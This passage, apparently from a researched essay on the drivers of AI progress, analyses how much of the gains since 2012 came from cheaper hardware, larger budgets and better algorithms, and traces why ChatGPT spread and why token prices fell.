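Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered another explanation in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. In her account, neural networks lost out for decades because general-purpose processors performed operations one after another and popular AI languages, such as Lisp, suited symbolic programs. They succeeded when GPUs, chips designed for games, turned out to suit them. Hooker compares Google's 16,000 processor cores with a project a year later that did the same task with four GPUs and two ordinary cores.

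LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, likewise called the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware". The weights in Rosenblatt's machine were dials turned by electric motors. Bell Labs designed special neural-network chips in the 1990s, but the market for reading cheques was far too small to pay for a new generation of chips every year or two. Video game players bought millions of graphics cards, enough to fund new chips that often, and Nvidia spent some of the proceeds on CUDA, the 2006 software that let programmers use the cards for other calculations.

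Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, intended CUDA for weather simulation and oil exploration, and investors thought it was a waste of money. The company's share price had fallen by 70 percent by the end of 2008, during the financial crash, and downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009. Hinton told a conference of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

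GPUs sharply cut the price of calculation for work that splits into thousands of identical pieces, but the price fell much less for everything else. Planning solvers, for example, gained almost nothing from GPUs before 2020. This fits badly with Moravec's and Sutton's descriptions of computing power as something that grows steadily and that every method can draw on. If game players had wanted a different sort of chip, the calculation that AlexNet needed might have stayed expensive for several more years.

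But luck cannot be the whole explanation, because the match between networks and GPUs was not entirely an accident. Multiplying tables of numbers is among the most common jobs in science and engineering, and Cray had built supercomputers for it since the 1970s, so someone would probably have made cheap hardware for it eventually. GPUs also did nothing for support vector machines on ImageNet, at least as entrants used that method in the 2010 and 2011 contests.

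Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, which Hinton helped introduce in 2017 to recognize objects seen from unusual angles. It runs acceptably on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, because its computations do not divide easily into large multiplications. Few researchers now work on it. Nobody knows whether it would have done better on other hardware, since hardly anyone has been able to train a large one.

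## How much of the progress since 2012 comes from computing power

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2012. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as much. Methods and data also improved over those thirteen years, so researchers have tried to work out how much of the progress came from compute. They start by measuring how a model's error falls as they scale up its training.

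### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models and found that the error fell along smooth curves as each of these grew. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the version that most later work starts from:

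L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of e⁻², or 13.5 percent. The 1.69 is error that no model can remove, because text is never perfectly predictable. The middle term is the error from having too few weights, and the last is the error from having too little text.

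OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. For GPT-3, the formula's middle term is 0.061 and its last term is 0.251, so the predicted loss is 2.00. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. A model with 32 billion weights trained on 640 billion tokens has terms of 0.109 and 0.203, which also give a predicted loss of 2.00, but its training takes only 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI could therefore have reached the same predicted loss with about 60 percent less compute by training a smaller model on more tokens.

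GPT-3 had so many weights and so little text because Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. Hoffmann's group later advised increasing weights and text at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises what later researchers think Kaplan's group got wrong in 2020: it used small models, did not count the weights that turn tokens into numbers, and kept the opening phase of training at a fixed length whatever the size of the run.

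By the same formula, if the 32-billion-weight model gets ten times the compute, split the same way, the removable part of its loss falls from 0.31 to 0.22. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.16. As in chess, steady progress needs exponential growth in compute.

Researchers still use scaling laws to plan pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. These formulas leave out post-training, in which developers then train the model on worked answers and reward it for correct ones. Lower prediction error also doesn't improve a model's answers to, for example, a medical question by any fixed amount. Researchers can therefore use a scaling law to predict that more compute will reduce the error, but not what the model will then be able to do.

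### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, with a 90 percent interval of four to six times. Developers can get more compute by spending more or by buying more calculation per dollar, a ratio called price-performance.

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these increases give 5.2, which is consistent with the fivefold growth in compute. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms give each one's share of the growth, as they did for planning solvers. Better price-performance accounts for about 25 percent of the growth in compute (ln 1.49 / ln 5) and larger budgets for the other 75 percent.

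Part of the extra spending went on longer training. Epoch AI found from 38 models that the training time of leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which accounts for about 21 percent of the growth in compute. The remaining 54 percent comes from spending on more or better chips working at the same time. These shares are approximate, partly because the chip figures start three years after the others.

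Comparing two models gives a similar result. Google's 2016 neural translation system took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates that this cost about $200,000. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. It used 76,000 times as much compute and cost 2,500 times as much, so each dollar bought about 30 times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending again accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in compute. An older Epoch estimate, that training costs grew only 2.4-fold a year, would bring this nearer to 60 percent, which is still more than half.

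Chips have also improved unevenly. Their performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. During the eighteen months of slow growth, developers got more compute almost entirely by spending more.

A gain of 49 percent a year compounds to a little over sevenfold in five years, less than the tenfold that Moravec reported in 1976, so computing did not get cheaper any faster after 2012. The change was that companies also began to multiply their spending, because the results of each model gave them a reason to pay for a bigger one.

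### How fast methods have improved

Algorithmic progress means better methods, measured by how much less compute they need for the same result. Researchers estimate it in several ways, and the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained 15 popular image networks and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The requirement fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The comparison is clean because they ran the training themselves. But Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the accuracy target. If the target is easier, early networks can reach it with a little more compute, so new methods seem to matter less. An early network might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a harder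 target, which makes new methods appear to explain nearly all the progress.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated progress without choosing a performance target. They fitted a scaling law to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text. They modified the law so that a token or a weight in a later year could count for more than one in 2012, as if better methods had enlarged the data and the model. The fitted growth implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain a year.

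Compute and methods improved together, much as compute and performance rose together in Thompson and colleagues' five fields. This approach can separate their effects only because models from the same year differ in size. It also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the approach attributes some of the gains to the wrong factor. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimate by a factor of about ten.

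Language-model tests soon become too easy, which makes it hard to compare models released several years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. A model's expected score on a test is σ(s × (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, s is a slope fitted for each test, and σ is the S-shaped curve used in older neural networks. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50 percent. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fixes the scale with difficulty 0 and slope 1. GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should score 83 percent on it, and GPT-5, with 2.65, should score 93 percent. On a harder test the gap between them would be much wider.

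With capability on one scale, they could compare it with training compute and release date. Their main estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, with intervals from 2 to 50 across families of models. A simpler regression on the same data gave a factor of 20, and direct comparisons of pairs of models gave about 10.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The post fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains from post-training.

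This measures how fast later developers can match an earlier result, which is easier than achieving it first. They can train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the compute, but that 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the original. Trends fitted to a few data points can also be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

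Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that reviews most of these studies, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of about a tenfold gain a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. *gpt-oss-20b*, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, did much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with about the same compute, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about four times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and with a study of falling prices that found about three. The evidence is good enough to support a gain of several times a year, but not a more exact figure.

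### Dividing the credit

Effective compute is physical compute C multiplied by the gain from better methods A. If C grows fivefold in a year and A threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so compute's share of the growth is

ln(gC) / (ln(gC) + ln(gA))

where gC and gA are the yearly growth factors. With 5 and 3 this is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10), or 59 percent. The table repeats the calculation for each estimate, keeping the growth of compute at five.

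| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly gain from methods | Share due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image networks, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 | 75% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on two bodies of text, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 tests on one scale | 6 (2 to 50) | 47% (29% to 70%) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Review of earlier estimates | 10 (2 to 50) | 41% (29% to 70%) |
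| MIRI | Most efficient models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 28% to 37% |

An older comparison fits the upper rows. In 2013 Katja Grace looked at chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of solver, and concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. By that estimate, hardware accounts for between half and two-thirds of the progress. She warned that she had probably overestimated the gains from algorithms, because people keep better records where progress is fast.

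Growth in computing power accounts for about half of the growth in effective compute, give or take 20 percentage points. If better price-performance supplied a quarter of the growth in computing power, it accounts for about 15 percent of the growth in effective compute when methods improve threefold a year and 12 percent when they improve sixfold. On these figures, cheaper hardware explains less than a sixth of the progress in language models since 2020, and the rest came from larger budgets and better methods.

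### Why the shares mislead

Such figures don't show what would have happened without one of the causes, because the factors multiply, and removing one can ruin the result whatever its share. At the price Google paid per FLOP in 2016, Grok 4 would have cost about $15 billion instead of $500 million, and a company would probably not have trained it. At 2025 prices per FLOP, Google's 2016 budget of $200,000 would have bought about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat less than GPT-3 needed. Hardware and software complemented each other in the same way in the tests on SAT solvers.

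Dividing the logarithms also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach's group tested this by training language models of 1.6 million to 29 million weights with and without the main improvements that followed the transformer's invention in 2017. The savings hardly varied with scale across these small models. Most single changes saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes cut compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design, although multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7.

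Switching to the transformer saved more compute when the target loss was lower. The transformer's main predecessor was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap grows because the transformer's loss falls faster with each tenfold increase in compute.

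Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute levels of 2023, where they could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better split between weights and text contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, much of the progress that researchers had recorded as a stream of new ideas came from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as compute budgets grew, which is counted as progress in methods under the accounting formula.

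The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by five or six powers of ten. The group left out post-training and took its figures for the gains from better data from other people's work. A steeper slope for transformers is still plausible, because others have found the same in speech recognition.

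The slopes may also help explain why some methods arrived so late. Epoch estimates from the group's curves that the transformer's advantage is 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that trend continues at smaller scales, the advantage disappears near 10¹³ FLOP, which is still almost 200 times the compute of LeCun's 1989 digit reader. This extrapolation rests on only two points, but it suggests that a researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1989 and tried it on a workstation would have seen no reason to keep it.

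*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the C × A model for this reason and offers an extreme alternative, in which better methods raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that model, when compute is too limited, even a very good new method adds nothing until somebody builds a bigger computer. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two models, since the smaller improvements worked at every scale that Gundlach's group tried.

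Finding good methods also takes compute. Media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for training its released models or answering users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", so researchers have to test them at large scale too. One commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if the price of computing had never fallen, most of the clever methods would never have appeared, because nobody could have afforded the trial and error behind them. That is hard to prove for any single method, but it agrees with the chess programmers' experience with test games.

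Data has no term of its own in C × A either, so better data counts as a better method. According to Epoch's essay, better data is probably the larger part of what the estimates measure. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain from methods, yet their designs are not very different. The essay relies here on the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the change from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and text written by other models. Companies also now pay people a great deal to produce training examples, and Surge AI, which sells them, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. The essay leaves open whether the numbers support this explanation, because some studies tried to leave out models trained on such data and still found very fast progress.

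The amount of text matters as well as its quality, and Hoffmann's formula gives a rough estimate of how much. IBM's speech group had 100 million words in the 1980s, or perhaps 130 million tokens. With that much text, the formula's last term is about 2.2, so even a model with unlimited weights would have a loss near 3.9. It would give the right next token a probability of about 2 percent, against 13.5 percent for GPT-3. The exact figures mean little, because IBM's collection is much smaller than anything Hoffmann's group tested, but it is clear that having less text makes predictions worse. A typist would have needed some 30,000 working years to enter GPT-3's text.

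### GPT-5 and the compute that does not count

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which did better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 on coding, search and many other tasks. Earlier whole-number versions of GPT had each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that GPT-5 very probably used less than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 took about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, it took roughly half of GPT-4.5's. In the accounting formula, compute's share of this improvement would be negative.

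The saving came from new post-training techniques. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then found ways to train models to work through problems in steps, and discovered that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch's round-number example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training can be matched using the new techniques with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

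OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, suitable training problems and compute for experiments, while rivals were selling better coding models. So the final training run got smaller, though the company's total use of compute did not. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

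GPT-5 was an extreme case, but most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Had they followed the trend for the largest training runs, they would have used more than fifty times as much as GPT-4. Threefold growth over that period is only about 1.55-fold a year. At that rate, if methods improved threefold a year, compute's share of the progress in the best models falls from 59 percent to about 29 percent. If methods improved tenfold a year, the share is 16 percent. The answer therefore depends as much on which models a researcher follows as on which estimate of methods they choose.

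The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses while it answers. Models trained in the new way, usually called reasoning models, write out their working at length before they reply. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 500-token answer uses roughly 20 times as much compute as one that gives the answer at once. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Since then the best score on Epoch's capabilities index, which applies the method of the 2025 Ho study to newer data, has risen by 14 points a year, while models that do not reason in this way have gained only 6 points a year.

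More than half of the recent pace thus depends on reasoning models. Their gain comes from a new training method, more post-training compute and more compute per answer, and the index can't separate these effects. The extra compute per answer also makes estimates of algorithmic progress less reliable when they include these models. If a model matches an older one with a tenth of the training compute but uses twenty times as much compute per answer, some of the computation has moved from training, which the developer pays for, to use, which the user pays for.

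### Whether scaling is slowing

By late 2025, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had persuaded many people that scaling was finished. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5, its largest model, was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a much smaller Anthropic model, and considered this a disaster. GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed the old trend.

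A disappointing product is weak evidence that the returns to compute have fallen, because users may have expected more than the scaling laws predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, instead compares the eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. They came out within eight months, so their methods can't have differed much, and the relation between their compute and their test scores shows the effect of scale alone. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, scored about as well as this relation predicted, or slightly better.

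This check covers only eight models from one company, and only tests with known answers. Still, it agrees with Hoffmann's formula, which predicts a slightly smaller return from each tenfold increase in computing power. Pre-training seems to have kept working as predicted. Developers turned away from it because post-training had become a much cheaper way to get the same improvement.

That advantage may be temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that developers have scaled the compute for reasoning techniques tenfold every four months. When post-training was 1 percent of the total compute, tripling it added only about 2 percent to the total. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch expected growth in training compute to resume for that reason, and predicted that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5. When Epoch listed its main findings in July 2026,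 two months before GPT-6 Astra came out, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, then a year old. Companies seldom publish these figures, so a larger run may have gone unnoticed.

Training runs also cannot keep getting longer forever, because a developer that starts a run now is stuck with today's methods and chips, while one that waits gets better ones. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the run that delivers the most effective compute by a given date lasts 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about that length around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. If methods instead improve tenfold a year, as in Epoch's later essay, the best length is under five months. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so that growth would slow if runs stopped getting longer, unless developers bought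 chips even faster.

Cost also limits how much training runs can grow. If training costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, training one model would cost more than $260 billion in 2030. Chip supply may also fall short. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds and the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of the world's new chips will double each year.

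For now, AI companies have room to keep increasing their compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, after $433 million in the whole of 2023. The companies are acting as if more compute still brings gains, although much of this capacity goes to experiments and serving customers.

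Both sides are therefore partly right, but about different quantities. The returns to pre-training have followed the curve fitted in 2022, and total spending on compute is still rising several-fold a year. The fivefold yearly growth of the largest single training runs looks harder to sustain, because it has depended on multiplying budgets and running times that started small.

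## Why people and firms could suddenly use it

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, but for more than two years few people outside the software industry used it. On 30 November 2022 the company opened ChatGPT, a web page where anyone could type questions to a related model for free. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023. OpenAI had used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 before it began selling access, so that amount of computing power was not enough by itself to attract the public.

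### Training a model to answer

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, as if the first had come from a list of writing exercises.

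Ouyang's group at OpenAI trained GPT-3 further in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the group trained GPT-3 on these examples. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a contractor prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is again the S-shaped curve. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a 73 percent chance. Finally, GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-3's weights to raise the scores. A penalty for straying from the version produced by the first step made GPT-3 less likely to produce strange text that happened to score well.

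The group called the result InstructGPT and tested it on prompts from customers whose data had not been used to train it. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT in 85 percent of comparisons, or 71 percent if GPT-3 received a carefully chosen opening text before each prompt. That text came from a contest in which two of the researchers each searched for an hour. Skilled users could therefore have got part of the improvement out of GPT-3 in 2020, but most people would not have known to try.

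The same contractors had supplied the training data, which might have biased the test towards InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had played no part in the training, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. A more serious limitation is that preference does not measure knowledge. The larger InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the 1.3-billion-weight model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

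The underlying model had hardly changed. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3, and the extra training of its largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days (each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), or 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that this extra training did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, told *MIT Technology Review* in March 2023 that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors, and that customers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year.

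ChatGPT's model, GPT-3.5, was nonetheless better than the GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI had trained it on computer code and more recent text. *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, reports that it scored 64.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Epoch AI gives GPT-3 a score of 43.9 percent, and guessing would score 25 percent. The period from 2020 to 2022 is only a rough natural experiment, because OpenAI improved both the model's knowledge and how it responded to users. Only the comparison in Ouyang's study separates the two effects.

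Pre-training the small InstructGPT, a GPT-3 with 1.3 billion weights, and the 6-billion-weight model that became its reward model took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Google had used half that amount on its translation system in 2016, at a cost of about $200,000. A large company could therefore have paid for both models in 2016, if it had known about the transformer (published the next year) and about training on human rankings. But nobody tested whether the public would have adopted such a small model, and its answers would have contained many more factual errors than ChatGPT's.

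### A free page on the web

For most of Ouyang's project, OpenAI chose customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees. It dropped the waitlist in November 2021 and made InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022. For the next ten months, anyone in a supported country could use an instruction-trained model on the web, but only through a page designed for programmers, who paid by the token after a free trial. Public use stayed small, so instruction training was not enough either.

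A free chat page was not enough by itself. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3 as a free web page for American users. It had 175 billion weights, as many as GPT-3, but it never attracted anything like ChatGPT's audience. Meta had trained it for conversation, and it was much worse than ChatGPT at carrying out requests. ChatGPT was also free, and it usually did what people asked. One failed product is weak evidence, since Meta's reputation and limited marketing may have played a part, but the two cases together suggest that a chatbot needed both free access and the ability to carry out requests to attract a large audience.

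The web let OpenAI reach those people without selling them anything. A model of 175 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 350 gigabytes, about eleven times the memory of the best graphics card for home computers in 2025. In the cloud, thousands of people share the machines that hold one model, each using it for a few seconds at a time. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 5.3 billion people were online in 2022, most of whom already had a phone that could open a web page. OpenAI also released a phone app in May 2023. MYCIN's builders, by contrast, would have had to persuade each hospital to buy a computer that could run Interlisp.

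Widespread use also depended on computing power, specifically its price in phones, networks and data centres. Telephone companies, retailers and social networks had paid for this equipment over twenty years. In 1995, few people had a connection fast enough to make releasing a working model to the public worthwhile. Dependence on the cloud has since weakened. Epoch AI found that models that run on consumer hardware match a frontier model's performance within about a year.

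### How an answer became cheaper

ChatGPT opened before most of the fall in token prices. According to Epoch AI, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 in September 2022, and GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 in March 2023. Someone who asks ten questions a day, at 1,000 tokens per question and answer, uses 300,000 tokens a month. At $20 per million, the list price of that use was $6 a month. OpenAI covered the actual cost, which was lower because a list price includes a margin. For 100 million such users, the list price would have been $600 million a month. Cheaper tokens helped keep ChatGPT free, but they came too late to explain the first rush of users.

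Stanford HAI tracked the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5's score of 64.8 on MMLU. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, when the cheapest such model was Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B. Stanford HAI describes this as a more than 280-fold fall in about 18 months, but the two dates are 23 months apart, so the annual fall was about 19-fold, not 43-fold.

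Nobody has published a full breakdown of this fall, but a rough one is possible. A common estimate for AI chips is that the cost of a given calculation falls by 30 percent a year, and at that rate it halves in 23 months. A model performs about two FLOP per weight for every token it produces, so one with 8 billion weights needs about 1/22 as much computation per token as one with 175 billion. The rest of the fall must come from better software for running models and from lower profit margins.

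| Cause | Factor, November 2022 to October 2024 | Share of the fall (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 2 | 12% |
| Fewer weights | 22 | 55% |
| Better running software and lower margins | 6.6 | 33% |

The second row assumes that GPT-3.5 had as many weights as GPT-3, which OpenAI has never confirmed. If it had fewer, the figure in the last row would be larger. The first row is the most reliable, and chips account for a small part of the fall on any reasonable estimate.

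Developers got small models to score well mainly by training them on more text. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 8 billion weights reaches GPT-3's predicted loss if it trains on 2.6 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as GPT-3 had. Training it would take about 40 percent of GPT-3's compute, and each answer would take a twenty-second as much. a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, names longer training of smaller models as a major reason for the fall in prices, along with better instruction training.

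Stanford HAI (2025) reports a larger reduction. By its count, the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU shrank 142-fold, from 540 billion weights in 2022 (Google's PaLM) to 3.8 billion in 2024 (Microsoft's Phi-3-mini). The comparison omits Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model that Hoffmann's group trained in 2022, which scored 67.5 percent. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is 18-fold, close to the figure in the table.

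The effect of competition is harder to measure. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Prices Tumble*, OpenAI cut its prices per token by nearly 90 percent from March 2023 to November 2024, while its models improved. Meta, Mistral and others also published the weights of their models, so any hosting company could sell them, and a16z thinks this squeezed margins throughout the industry.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the fall in AI prices came from technical progress and how much from competition. They reasoned that the price of an open-weight model stays near the cost of running it, because rivals can undercut anyone who charges much more. They therefore attributed the fall in open-weight prices to technical progress, and any faster fall across the whole market to shrinking profit margins. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science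 questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, which they broke down into multiplying factors of about 1.4 for chips, 3.2 for better methods and 1.2 for competition. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the price fell 11.7-fold a year, with factors of about 1.4, 3.3 and 2.5.

The estimate for methods is similar on both tests, but the estimate for competition differs between them. The ranges around the underlying figures overlap so much that competition might have contributed almost nothing or a good deal more. The price data also run from April 2024 to November 2025, so only the first six months coincide with the fall from $20 to $0.07.

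Other estimates of how fast prices fell are higher or lower, depending on what the researcher holds fixed. Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year across different levels of performance on six tests. The fastest falls were in the most recent year, so they are the least certain to last. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell 600-fold from 2020 to 2026, or about threefold a year, but the price of economy models halved only every 1.1 years, which is less than twofold a year. Some of the 600-fold fall presumably came from buyers being able to move to a cheaper class of model.

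### The price of a finished job

Customers want a job done, and a job now uses more tokens than it used to. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), an analysis of 151 test runs, warns that reasoning models may use orders of magnitude more tokens than models that answer directly. The extra tokens were most worthwhile on problems that need a sequence of inferences, and less so on recall questions or tests that models already nearly pass.

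Gundlach and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a whole test. This is why they found prices falling five to ten times a year, which is slower than most per-token estimates. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of a given score fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the weakest group.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model grew 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the best available result costs ten times more. About half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, was associated with higher spending per test, as was a much smaller share of the progress on mathematics and programming. Someone with a small fixed budget would therefore have seen science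 scores improve more slowly than the published records suggest.

Statistical agencies usually track the price of the same product from month to month. If one AI model sells for $2 all year and a rival twice as capable goes on sale in June for $2, this method records no change, although buyers can now get twice the capability for the same price. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) instead put 782 models on one scale of capability, estimated from their test scores, and calculated how the price of a given capability changed.

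By the usual method, the price per token fell 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Adjusted for capability, it fell about 40 percent a year. Estimates ranged from 29 to 59 percent, depending on how Zhu treated errors in the capability scale and which tests linked old models to new ones. Half of this decline came in February and September 2025, when strong, cheap models arrived, and there was no decline from January to July 2026.

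Zhu's data do not establish whether the price per finished task has fallen or risen. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, from August 2026, claimed that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The revised version withdraws the claim. A testing company had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had applied that count to every earlier month. Of the three resulting series, one rises 0.79 a year in logarithms and another falls 0.48, but the uncertainty ranges for all three include no change.

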